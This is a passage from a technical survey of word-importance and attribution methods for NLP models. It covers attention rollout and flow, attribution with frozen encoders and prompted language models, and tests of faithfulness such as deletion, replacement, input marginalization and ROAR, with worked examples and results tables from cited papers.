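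However, a model can give good results after discarding tokens even if the discarded words were important. By the time the model drops the key and value of "hate", later positions may already have incorporated the relevant information from it. A cache score is also meant to predict which tokens will matter for text the model hasn't generated yet, rather than to explain one output.

### Following the weights through the layers

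All the scores so far describe a single layer. To trace attention back to the input words, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, combine the weights of all layers. A transformer adds each attention output to the vector already at that position, so they first average the attention matrix $W$ of a layer, itself averaged over heads, with the identity matrix:

$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

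Attention rollout then multiplies these matrices from the top layer down. The result gives, for each position, a share for every input word.

Suppose a model without a causal mask, meaning that every position can attend to every other, reads "hate film". In the first layer, "hate" gives 0.2 of its attention to "film", and "film" gives 0.6 to "hate". In the second layer, "film" gives 0.2 to "hate". After averaging with the identity, these weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and each position keeps the rest for itself. Information from the word "hate" can reach the final vector at "film" by two routes:

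$$\underbrace{0.1\times0.9}_{\text{stays at "hate", then moves}}+\underbrace{0.3\times0.9}_{\text{moves, then stays at "film"}}=0.36$$

The share of "film" is the remaining 0.64. The second layer's raw weight on "hate" was only 0.2 because it doesn't include the information from "hate" that the first layer had already mixed into "film".

Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from the final vector back to each word. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so "hate" gets $0.1+0.3=0.4$ and "film" gets $0.1+0.7=0.8$. These scores add up to 1.2, so they are not shares. In deeper models the routes overlap, and the maximum flow is much harder to compute. The computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes 10,000 times as much. For rollout, it grows with the square.

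Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after phrases such as "the key to the cabinets". They compared each score with gradients and with the effect of replacing a word with an unknown-word token. The table gives rank correlations averaged over 2,000 sentences.

| Score | Replacement, first layer | Replacement, last layer | Gradients, last layer |
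|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Tracing the last layer's weights back to the input more than doubles their correlation with the effect of replacing words. But the raw weights of the first layer, where each vector still represents a single word, correlate almost as well. A single noun determines the answer on this task, which probably raises every score.

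Neither rollout nor flow helped much on sentiment. For a small relative of BERT trained on SST, the last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema checked only 100 sentences and didn't report the effect of replacing words in this model, so the low correlations may be partly due to the gradients. But rollout also has obvious limits. It leaves out the value vectors, so a separator with a high weight and a tiny vector is counted at its full weight. By convention, it splits credit equally between attention and the existing vector, which is wrong wherever one of the two is much longer. Its scores also don't depend on which output is being explained, so in a review with both praise and criticism, it ranks the words the same way for "positive" as for "negative".

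Abnar and Zuidema themselves pointed out a further problem with using rollout on language models that read from left to right. A causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself, and any credit that reaches it stays there. Suppose the second token splits its attention equally between itself and the first in every layer. After averaging with the identity matrix, it keeps 0.75 of its credit per layer. After 12 layers it has $0.75^{12}$, or about 3%, and rollout credits the first token with the other 97%.

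In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified model with only attention layers. As the number of layers grows, the product of the attention matrices puts all its weight on the first token, at every position and whatever the text. Limiting each position to a window of recent tokens slows this but doesn't prevent it, because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so some path to the first token always remains. Abnar and Zuidema suggested correcting for the number of positions that each token can attend to.

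In practice, rollout has done poorly on such models. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) applied it to question answering, where the answer was a marked phrase in the text. Only 23% of rollout's score fell on the answer, compared with 74% for their own method. Their method weakens the attention to one token at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the answer, which takes one run per token, as leave-one-out does. On images, most of rollout's score fell on the last two image patches. They suspected the causal mask, but the mask alone should favor the beginning, so something else was probably involved as well.

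Even without a mask, rollout becomes less informative as models get deeper. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, trained transformers to predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. Repeated averaging makes the rows of the rollout matrix more alike, until every position has the same shares. The largest difference between any two rows, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.17 with three layers, 0.0008 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed. In the deepest models, rollout therefore gives a single ranking for the whole input and can't show how the tokens' contributions differ between positions.

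That ranking only partly agreed with the one from a gradient-based attribution method. On average, the two methods shared 50% to 78% of their top six measurements, depending on the model's depth, but the correlation over all 72 was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues conclude that rollout describes how attention spreads and should not count as a faithful explanation of a prediction. They tested models that take tables as input and trained each one only three times, but the averaging works the same way for text.

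Restarting long chains of attention can keep them from erasing the differences between tokens. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, do this with PageRank, the method Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. Importance passes from token to token along the attention weights, but at every step 15% of it returns to a fixed starting distribution that favors recent tokens. They then multiply each token's result by the length of its value vector, and always keep the first four tokens to account for attention sinks.

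The table compares two versions of their method with SnapKV, which relies on attention from the most recent positions, and Expected Attention, which estimates future attention directly. It shows average scores on two sets of long-text tasks after 50% or 90% of the cache is discarded.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench, 50% | Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench, 90% | Qwen3-8B, RULER, 50% | Qwen3-8B, RULER, 90% |
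|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache, for comparison | 45.4 | 45.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| SnapKV | 43.7 | 33.2 | 55.2 | 23.4 |
| Expected Attention | 47.1 | 35.8 | 86.7 | 58.9 |
| PageRank, selected and recent tokens | 47.5 | 36.9 | 86.5 | 58.5 |
| PageRank, all tokens | 46.6 | 36.3 | 86.6 | 59.2 |

The PageRank scores are far better than recent attention but about equal to Expected Attention, so following attention over several steps may not explain the improvement. Kim and Park test this more cleanly on a set of essays, using the same attention weights with and without the extra steps. The extra steps made the score better at predicting which tokens would receive attention later, and discarding tokens by that score changed the model's output probabilities less. They report this comparison for a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

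## Which measures still work when the pretrained representations are frozen?

Freezing a model's representations stops training from changing them, but researchers can still compute gradients through them. Freezing does rule out any measure that gets its information about the task from how training changed the representations.

"Frozen" can describe three setups. A classifier may use frozen static embeddings, such as word2vec vectors, and learn only its own weights. A frozen encoder such as BERT may pass its contextual embeddings to a trained head, the small network that turns them into an output. Or a language model may do the task from an instruction or a few examples in its prompt, with no training for that task. The table shows which measures can differ between tasks in each setup, though a measure that can differ may still be inaccurate.

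| Measure | Static embeddings, trained classifier | Encoder, trained head | Language model with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation score or length of static embeddings | no | no | no |
| Attention and contextual embeddings inside the pretrained model | – | no | yes |
| Attention in a trained pooling layer | yes | yes | – |
| Gradients | yes | yes | yes |
| Leave-one-out | yes | yes | yes |

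### Frozen static embeddings

Suppose the pretrained embeddings have two entries, and the second is large for words about cinema. A classifier averages the embeddings of "I hate this film" and takes the dot product with $(-1, 0)$, the only weights it learned from the reviews. The average is $(-0.15, 0.7)$, so the output score is 0.15.

| Word | Embedding | Deviation score | Length | Gradient saliency | Gradient times input | Leave-one-out |
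|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| hate | (−1.0, 0.6) | 0.73 | 1.17 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| this | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.025 | −0.08 |
| film | (0.1, 2.0) | 1.75 | 2.00 | 0.25 | −0.025 | −0.08 |

Deviation score and length both rank "film" first because of an entry that the classifier ignores. With embeddings trained on the task, the labels would have pushed "hate" away from the neutral words, but here nothing has. Gradient times input and leave-one-out both rank "hate" first. (The other three words have negative leave-one-out scores because deleting any of them makes "hate" a larger share of the average.)

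Suppose a second classifier uses the same embeddings to detect texts about cinema, with the weights $(0,1)$. Gradient times input becomes 0.5 for "film", 0.15 for "hate" and 0.025 for the other two words. The deviation scores and lengths don't change. Their top word, "film", is now the right one, but only because this task happens to depend on the entry that varies most.

Averaging the embeddings makes gradient saliency the same for every word, whether the embeddings are frozen or trained. A nonlinear classifier on frozen embeddings can have different gradients at different words.

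### An exact score for averaged embeddings

For a linear classifier on averaged embeddings, there is no need to estimate anything. Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, propose SMER, which scores a word by running the classifier on that word as if it were a complete document. Let $\beta$ be the classifier's weights, $\beta_0$ its constant term and $e_i$ the embedding of word $i$. The raw score, or logit, of document $A$ is then

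$$\lambda(A)=\beta_0+\beta\cdot\frac1N\sum_i e_i=\frac1N\sum_i(\beta_0+\beta\cdot e_i)=\frac1N\sum_i\lambda(w_i)$$

The document's logit is exactly the average of its words' logits. In the sentiment example, the word logits are −0.2, 1.0, −0.1 and −0.1, which average 0.15.

A document's logit is the average of its words' logits when every word has one fixed vector, the document vector is a plain average of the word vectors, and the classifier is linear apart from the final step that turns a logit into a probability. Probabilities don't average in the same way. For example, two words with logits of 4 and −2 make a document with a logit of 1 and a probability of 73%, while the average of their separate probabilities is 55%.

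The effect of deleting a word follows from the removal formula for the attention classifiers of 2019, with every attention weight equal to $1/N$:

$$\lambda(A)-\lambda(A_{\setminus i})=\frac{\lambda(w_i)-\lambda(A)}{N-1}$$

Within a document, SMER therefore ranks words in the same order as leave-one-out does on the logit scale, but the signs can differ. A word with a logit of 1 supports the prediction on its own, yet deleting it from a document with a logit of 2 strengthens the prediction, because the word was lowering the average.

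Dvořáčková and colleagues used SMER on a classifier of papers on COVID-19 and related research. The classifier predicts from a paper's abstract whether it will be cited more than the median. To compare SMER with other methods, they ranked the whole vocabulary, removed up to ten top-ranked words from the test abstracts and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. SMER scored 0.50, and the ranking by averaged LIME scores got 0.48. SHAP, which estimates each word's average contribution over many subsets of the text, scored 0.33, and random removal scored 0. The narrow lead over LIME suggests that an approximate method can perform nearly as well as SMER on a model this simple.

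Frozen embeddings let the classifier score words that never occurred in its labeled data. Dvořáčková and colleagues trained the embeddings on abstracts up to 2022 but the classifier only on papers from 2019 and 2020. The classifier still gave "omicron", which first appeared in the collection in 2021 or later, a score of 0.998 out of 1. If embeddings start at random and learn only from the labeled texts, a new word keeps its random vector.

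SMER's word scores account exactly for the classifier's output, but that output may be wrong. Another version of the classifier, trained on papers from 2018 and 2019, did slightly worse than guessing when Dvořáčková and colleagues tested it on the most and least cited papers of 2020. Its word logits still average exactly to the document's logit.

They also consider extending SMER to contextual embeddings. Averaging a word's vectors over all its occurrences gives it one fixed vector again, so the result still holds, but the context is lost. If the contextual vectors are kept instead, then with average pooling and a linear head, the document's logit is still the average of one logit per position. But each position's vector contains information from several words, so these logits are not scores for single words.

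### A frozen encoder under a trained head

To get scores for words, one has to go back through the encoder. Let $h$ be the pooled vector and $s=w\cdot h$ the output of a linear head. The gradient with respect to the input embedding $x_i$ is

$$g_i=J_i^\top w,\qquad J_i=\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}$$

The matrix $J_i$ depends on the frozen encoder and the sentence, so it is the same for every task. The information about the task is in the head's weights $w$. Similarly, in leave-one-out, deleting a word changes $h$ by a vector $\Delta_i$ that doesn't depend on the task, and the output changes by $w\cdot\Delta_i$.

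Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, point out a useful consequence in their work on image models. With a linear head, many attribution methods, including gradient times input and integrated gradients, give a weighted sum of the attributions for the separate entries of $h$. For text, that means

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_k w_k\,a_{ik}$$

where $a_{ik}$ is the attribution of word $i$ for entry $k$. Someone with many linear heads on one encoder could compute the $a_{ik}$ once per sentence and reuse them. Gradient saliency doesn't split up this way, because it takes the length of the combined gradient.

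If attribution stops at the inputs of a linear head, the choice of method hardly matters. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) trains a linear classifier on features from a frozen GPT-2 and notes that gradient times input and integrated gradients then have a fixed algebraic relation to SHAP, so agreement between them only checks the calculation. The study adds a classifier with a hidden layer to get a real comparison. The methods can also disagree when attribution continues through the encoder to the words, because the encoder is nonlinear.

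Two heads can also make identical predictions but produce different word scores. With the frozen embeddings from the example, suppose a head has weights $(-0.5,0)$ for "negative" and $(0.5,0)$ for "positive". For the "negative" score, gradient times input gives "hate" 0.125 and "film" −0.0125. Adding $(0,1)$ to both sets of weights raises both class scores by 0.7 for this sentence, so softmax gives the same probabilities. But "film" now gets 0.49 and "hate" only 0.28, which makes "film" look like the main reason for the negative prediction.

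The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on these probabilities, so training does not favor one head over the other. Gairola and colleagues show the effect on an image model by putting images of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the positive attribution for one class fell on the image of that class. In one example, the share was 65.7% with one head and 11.9% with another that always made the same predictions. They propose training the head with binary cross-entropy instead, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so adding the same amount to every class score changes the loss. Heads trained this way gave better-localized attributions across several frozen image models. For a task with two classes, explaining the difference between the two scores is simpler. In the text example, this gives "hate" 0.25 and "film" −0.025 with either head.

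The attention weights inside the frozen encoder don't depend on the task head. If one head detects sentiment and another detects topic, "I hate this film" has the same attention map for both. The same is true of anything computed only from the encoder, including rollout, value-weighted attention and deviation scores of contextual embeddings. These measures can show how the encoder mixes information from different words, but not which of that information the head uses.

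Fine-tuning, which continues to train the encoder on the task, would let the attention weights adapt, but the changes may be modest. Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) compared BERT's attention before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. On six of them, the last two layers changed most. Some heads attended more to nouns, direct objects or negation words after fine-tuning, but the weights on these words were negligible compared with those on BERT's special tokens. They conclude that the heavy attention to special tokens generally comes from pretraining.

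In many classifiers, the head uses only the vector at the special token that starts BERT's input, so averages over all tokens can hide an important change at that position. *Pretrained Transformers for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2020) reports that this token attended mostly to punctuation before fine-tuning and quite differently afterward, while the average attention pattern stayed roughly the same. The finding comes from inspecting attention maps by eye, so it is suggestive at best.

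An attention layer trained on top of the frozen vectors can adapt to the task. Suppose it gives each position a weight proportional to $e^{q\cdot x_i}$, where only $q$ is trained. With the frozen vectors from the example, $q=(-2,0)$ puts 76% of the weight on "hate", and $q=(0,2)$ puts 90% on "film". But if an encoder has already combined information from different words, the weights apply to contextual embeddings rather than individual words, and they have the same weaknesses as the attention weights in the LSTM classifiers of 2019.

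### The weighting that an encoder brings with it

A frozen encoder also affects how much each word can matter to any head. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, measured this without reference to a task. They used integrated gradients, with padding tokens as the baseline, to attribute every entry of the sentence vector to every entry of each word's embedding. They then took the square root of the sum of each word's squared attributions and rescaled the results so that the average word in a sentence had a weight of 1.

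Kurita and colleagues then tested how well information gain predicts these weights, using 3,000 sentences from a set of similarity tasks. Information gain here compares the words in sentences containing a given word with the words in the whole corpus. They were interested in contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of similar sentences together and pushes others apart. In unsupervised SimCSE, for example, the similar pair is one sentence encoded twice with different random parts of the network switched off. The table gives the share of variance in the word weights that information gain explains.

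| Model and source of the sentence vector | Pretrained only | After further training | Training method or resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, start token | 0.0% | 32.4% | unsupervised SimCSE |
| RoBERTa, start token | 2.0% | 29.7% | unsupervised SimCSE |
| BERT, average | 24.4% | 22.9% | SBERT |
| RoBERTa, average | 4.2% | 31.4% | SRoBERTa |
| MPNet, average | 0.6% | 21.6% | all-mpnet-base-v2 |

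The figure of 0.0% means that BERT's weights have no linear relation to information gain, though they may still differ between words. BERT with average pooling is an exception to the overall trend, because information gain already explained 24.4% of the variance before the further training. The relation still became steeper after it, from 0.08 more weight per unit of information gain in BERT to 0.16 in SBERT.

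Kurita and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. Contrastive training teaches a model to distinguish a sentence that matches a given sentence from a random one, and the matching sentence tends to contain words that occur together with those in the given sentence. If a sentence vector is the average of its word vectors and similarity is a dot product, the similarity of two sentences is the average of the dot products between their word vectors. From this they derive a lower bound on the training objective that has the same form as skip-gram's objective, with the whole sentence as the window. At the optimum of that bound, half the squared length of a word's vector is approximately the word's information gain, as in the theorem by Oyama and colleagues.

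The experiments are stronger evidence than the derivation, which ignores how attention mixes words and concerns a bound rather than the objective itself. The derivation also assumes average pooling, but two of the largest increases in the table are in models that use the start token instead.

The weights a frozen encoder gives to words can work against a task. "Not", for example, should have low information gain. If the encoder gives it little weight, removing it hardly changes the sentence vector, so a sentiment head has only a small difference to use. The head can amplify that difference, but it can't recover one the encoder has erased. A gradient-based score for "not" would then correctly be low, even if the review's meaning depends on the word. However, information gain explains at most about a third of the variance, so it can't predict how a particular encoder treats a particular word.

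### Language models that learn the task from a prompt

A prompt includes a description of the task, which can affect attention weights and contextual embeddings even though every parameter is frozen. In a model that processes text from left to right, the description can affect only the vectors at its own positions and later ones. If a question about a review comes after the review, the vectors at the review's words are the same whether the question is about sentiment or topic. If the question comes first, those vectors can reflect the task.

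The output to explain is usually the probability of an answer word. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) used the difference in probability between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one for most of their methods. They built prompts in which all the examples but one fit two rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling their number, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. A good attribution method should rank the decisive example among the top two, since a model can identify the rule by comparing that example with any other.

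Ye and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Leave-one-out generally did best, and attention weights generally did poorly. Among the gradient methods, gradient saliency tended to do best and integrated gradients did worst. Gradient methods also tended to do worse in larger models. On three of the six tasks, which involved simple rules about words and grammar, no method worked well. The main experiments used models fine-tuned to solve these tasks reliably, but Ye and colleagues report the same overall conclusions without fine-tuning.

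Ye and colleagues suggest that multiplying the gradient by the embedding didn't help because an embedding's length mostly reflects general properties of the word, such as its frequency. They suspect the problem with integrated gradients is its path from a zero vector to the real prompt. Halfway along, the input may no longer describe the same task, so the gradients there would explain something else.

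Even leave-one-out often missed the decisive example. The results for the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, show why. The table covers the task with added or doubled letters and a second task where the answer is either the letter at a certain position or the letter that differs from the rest.

| Task | Correct without the decisive example, by rule | Leave-one-out ranks the example in the top two |
|---|---|---|
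| Add or multiply | 34.5% (add), 65.5% (multiply) | 93.1% |
| Position or odd letter | 98.0% (position), 0.5% (odd letter) | 58.2% |

On the second task, the model nearly always defaulted to the rule that position mattered. When that rule was correct, the model could answer correctly without the decisive example, so removing the example had little effect. Ye and colleagues treat this as a limitation of leave-one-out, but a low score is arguably correct if the model never needed the example. The score would be misleading only if the model did use the example but would have given the same answer by default, and leave-one-out can't detect that case.

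Results on ordinary text are also unfavorable to attention. In *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) gave the chat model Vicuna eight examples in its prompt. They then compared several scores with the words people had marked in 100 texts from each of two datasets.

| Source of the scores | Tweets by sentiment | Whether one sentence follows from another |
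|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Random scores (full test sets) | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Shapley value sampling, which averages a word's contribution over many random orders of adding the words, did best in a removal test on both datasets. Attention's agreement with people was close to random. But when Zhou and colleagues tuned only the constant terms in RoBERTa, using the same number of examples, attention agreed with people about as well as the other methods did. This isn't a clean test of freezing, because the two models also differ in size, design and pretraining.

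### Frozen and fine-tuned models compared

A direct comparison would score the same texts with a trained head on a frozen encoder and with a fine-tuned copy of that encoder. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, come fairly close. They fine-tuned a language model to predict a user's rating of a film from a written profile of the user's tastes, and averaged each profile word's gradient attributions over many users. They repeated the attribution analysis with the pretrained model and a random head, with a completely random model, and with the fine-tuned model on shuffled profiles.

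| Comparison with the fine-tuned model | Rank correlation | Shared words in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, random head | 0.45 | 11 |
| Random model | 0.23 | 11 |
| Fine-tuned model, shuffled words | 0.81 | 10 |

Mamie and van den Bergh conclude that the attributions shouldn't count as evidence of what the model learned from fine-tuning. Words for film genres received only about half as much attribution as other words, and none were in the top 20. But the overlap of 11 words between the top-20 lists may not be much higher than chance. The reported significance levels suggest that the analysis covered only about 48 words, in which case two random lists of 20 would share about eight.

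The random head is a larger problem for the comparison. It has no information about the task, so the experiment can't show what a trained head on the frozen model would have contributed. The low scores for genre words may also be accurate. When Mamie and van den Bergh changed a profile from romance to crime, the predicted ratings shifted by about the same amount for romance, action and crime films, so the model didn't seem to use genre to match films with users.

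Partial freezing also affects word scores. In *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model to turn building regulations into computer code. They trained one version by updating all the weights, another with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and a third with QLoRA, which also stores the frozen weights at lower precision. To score each word in a regulation, they removed it and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct code, skipping common words like "the". Over 79 regulations, the LoRA and QLoRA scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with each other, but only 0.29 with the scores from the fully trained version.

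The training method affects which words matter, even when importance is measured by leave-one-out. In the regulations shown, the fully trained model often depended on fewer words. But even the two similar methods agreed only moderately, and the comparison has only one model of each kind, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs. LoRA also changes the contextual embeddings, so these models aren't strictly frozen encoders.

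*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) recommends subtracting the pretrained model's integrated gradients from those of the fine-tuned model. In its example, "headache" has the highest score after fine-tuning, but the score of "mild" increased more, so the fine-tuned scores alone don't show which word gained most from the training. The subtraction makes sense only if both sets of scores are on the same scale. For this reason, Mamie and van den Bergh compared ratios and rankings instead of subtracting raw gradients.

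The way a model produces its answer can affect how well a measure works, even when the pretrained encoder is the same. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]* fine-tuned BERT to detect dementia from speech transcripts. One version filled in a masked word at the end of a prompt, and another used an ordinary classification head on the start token. They hid the words with the highest integrated gradients for "dementia" and then restored them, which should raise the predicted probability of dementia. Restoring the top 20% raised it by 0.081 with the ordinary head but lowered it by 0.035 with the masked word. In a third version, which had the same prompt but an ordinary head, it rose by 0.079, so the prompt's wording alone can't explain the difference. The vector at the masked word nevertheless contained the most information about the diagnosis. The test set had only 48 transcripts,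 and all the encoders were fine-tuned, but the result is a reason not to assume that a method validated with a trained head will work equally well with a prompt.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that attribution methods performed significantly differently on models fine-tuned on a dataset than on instruction-tuned models used without further training. It also found that replacements for removed words need to be chosen with particular care for the instruction-tuned models, because unnatural text can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the missing word.

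## How can one test whether an importance score is right?

Most of the comparisons so far treat the effect of removing words as the right answer. But removing a word leaves a gap or a substitute, and the output may change because the altered text is odd rather than because the word is missing. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a sentiment classifier rated positive with a probability of 97.9%. Replacing the comma after "clearly" with padding lowered the probability to 89.0%. The comma probably doesn't carry that much sentiment. The classifier had little reason to learn what padding in the middle of a sentence means, and neural networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

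Redundant words cause a different problem. Here is an invented classifier's response to "terrible, awful film":

| Words removed | Probability of "negative" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.97 | – |
| film | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| terrible | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| awful | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| terrible and awful | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Leave-one-out gives each adjective 0.02, hardly more than "film", although the two together score 0.47. The scores correctly describe the effect of removing one word, but someone who reads them as a list of the evidence would conclude that there was almost none. Removing the words one after another doesn't show how much each adjective matters either, because whichever is removed first gets 0.02 and the other gets 0.45.

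### Deletion, masking and replacement

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the verdict on a score depends on the way of removing words. They kept the 20% of tokens that a score ranked highest, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts, filtering out tokens that indicate a label. Then they calculated how much of the prediction survived:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(x_r)-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}$$

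Here $s(x)$ is the probability of the prediction for the full text, $s(x_r)$ the probability after the change, and $s(\varnothing)$ the probability for an empty text. In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a probability of 0.78, and an empty text gets 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, a retention of 0.79. Filling the gaps with random words gives 0.61, a retention of 0.39.

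Almost any fifth of a text preserves something, so Basu and Chakraborty compared each result with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the score beats, and 50% is chance. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. These are some of the win rates:

| Model and texts | Score | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentence pairs | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
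| Llama 3.2 3B, sentence pairs | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long film reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sentence pairs | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

On the sentence pairs, attention in Llama looks slightly better than gradients if one deletes the other words, but worse than a random choice if one replaces them. On long reviews, replacement gave higher win rates for most models, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves text that barely resembles a review. The 44-point gap was the largest. On short texts, the median difference was only 1.7 points, and switching between deletion and replacement moved 5 of 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

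Masking words can be a worse test of importance scores than deleting them. On short reviews, GPT-2's attention weights had a win rate of 59.8% when words were deleted and 12.9% when they were replaced with a token for unknown words. GPT-2 never learned what such a token means, so the lower win rate probably reflects broken inputs more than bad scores.

The random sets were as informative as the second removal method. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and score had a win rate below 50%. Six of the 18 were above 47%, which is close to chance, but the lowest was 29.5%. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often ranked function words at the start of the sentence highest. Such failures are easy to miss without a random comparison. In a related test on the steps of written-out reasoning, one Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, which looks excellent, but a win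 rate of 19%. Its comprehensiveness was high because removing almost any of the steps would have ruined the answer.

### Averaging over likely replacements

Kim and colleagues' remedy for strange inputs is to ask how the output would change if some other plausible word stood in the gap. They call this input marginalization. A language model estimates how likely each vocabulary entry $v$ is at position $i$, given the rest of the text $x_{\setminus i}$, and the classifier's output is averaged with those weights:

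$$p(y\mid x_{\setminus i})=\sum_v p(y\mid x_{i\to v})\;p(v\mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{i\to v}$ is the text with $v$ at position $i$. Suppose the likely fillers for "I … this film" are as follows:

| Filler | Likelihood | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| love | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| hate | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| saw | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| like | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The average is 0.305, compared with 0.95 for the full text, so "hate" has an importance of about 0.65 on the probability scale. Kim and colleagues use the difference in log odds instead. Replacing the comma in "clearly, great fun" with "not" lowers the probability of "positive" to 45.7%, but "not" has a likelihood of only 0.2% there, so it moves the average by about a tenth of a percentage point.

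Kim and colleagues tested the scores on 700 short film reviews by replacing the top-ranked words, up to 20% of each text, with words sampled from BERT. They measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability, which should be small if the ranking is good. The area was 0.497 for their method, 0.517 for leave-one-out with a token for unknown words and 0.528 for leave-one-out with padding. The gain is modest, and the test somewhat favors their method because they also used replacements from BERT to compute its scores.

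The method also takes a lot of computation. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and the classifier must run once for each entry at every word position. Skipping fillers with a likelihood below 0.00001 left an average of 791 and barely changed the scores, but a 20-word sentence would still take nearly 16,000 runs. With a threshold of 0.001, 33 fillers remained and the correlation with the full calculation was still 0.993. Malon (2021), in *Overcoming Poor Word Embeddings with Word Definitions*, used an even simpler version that counts a word as critical if some replacement with a likelihood above 5% changes the predicted label. No position can have more than 19 replacements above that likelihood.

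The scores depend on the language model that proposes the fillers. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, presumably because the retrained BERT gave "film" a higher probability in that position. By the same logic, any word that the language model predicts with certainty from its context gets a score of zero, however much the classifier uses it. Averaging over fillers also doesn't solve the redundancy problem. Most plausible fillers for "terrible, … film" are negative, so "awful" would still score close to zero.

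### Retraining after removal

If gaps are a problem because the model wasn't trained on them, one can train a new model on texts with gaps. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test from image recognition, does this. One masks the top-ranked 10% of words in every text, trains a new model on the masked texts and measures its performance, then does the same for 20%, 30% and so on. If the ranking is good, performance should fall faster than with random masking.

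Redundant words can still make a faithful score look wrong. If the score highlights "terrible" because the first model used mainly that word, a new model trained with "terrible" masked can learn to use "awful" and do just as well. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) therefore recompute the scores with the new model after every round and keep the earlier masks in place, as described in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. A faithful score should then highlight "awful". On an artificial problem with four interchangeable informative features among 16, this recursive version matched the known correct order, while plain ROAR did not.

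They summarize the result in one number. Let $b(r)$ be the performance after random masking of a share $r$ of the words, and $p(r)$ the performance after masking the top-ranked share:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

A value of 100% means performance drops immediately to the level of fully masked texts, and 0% means the ranking is no better than random. The table gives averages over five training runs for three of their eight datasets.

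| Task and model | Attention | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST), LSTM | 15.7% | 7.6% | 28.0% | 37.8% |
| Film reviews (SST), RoBERTa | – | 26.1% | 18.6% | 32.9% |
| Sentence pairs, LSTM | 36.5% | 18.7% | −10.7% | −13.9% |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | – | 50.7% | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| Questions that need three facts, LSTM | 77.7% | 73.0% | 53.9% | 25.9% |
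| Questions that need three facts, RoBERTa | – | 34.0% | 22.4% | −27.9% |

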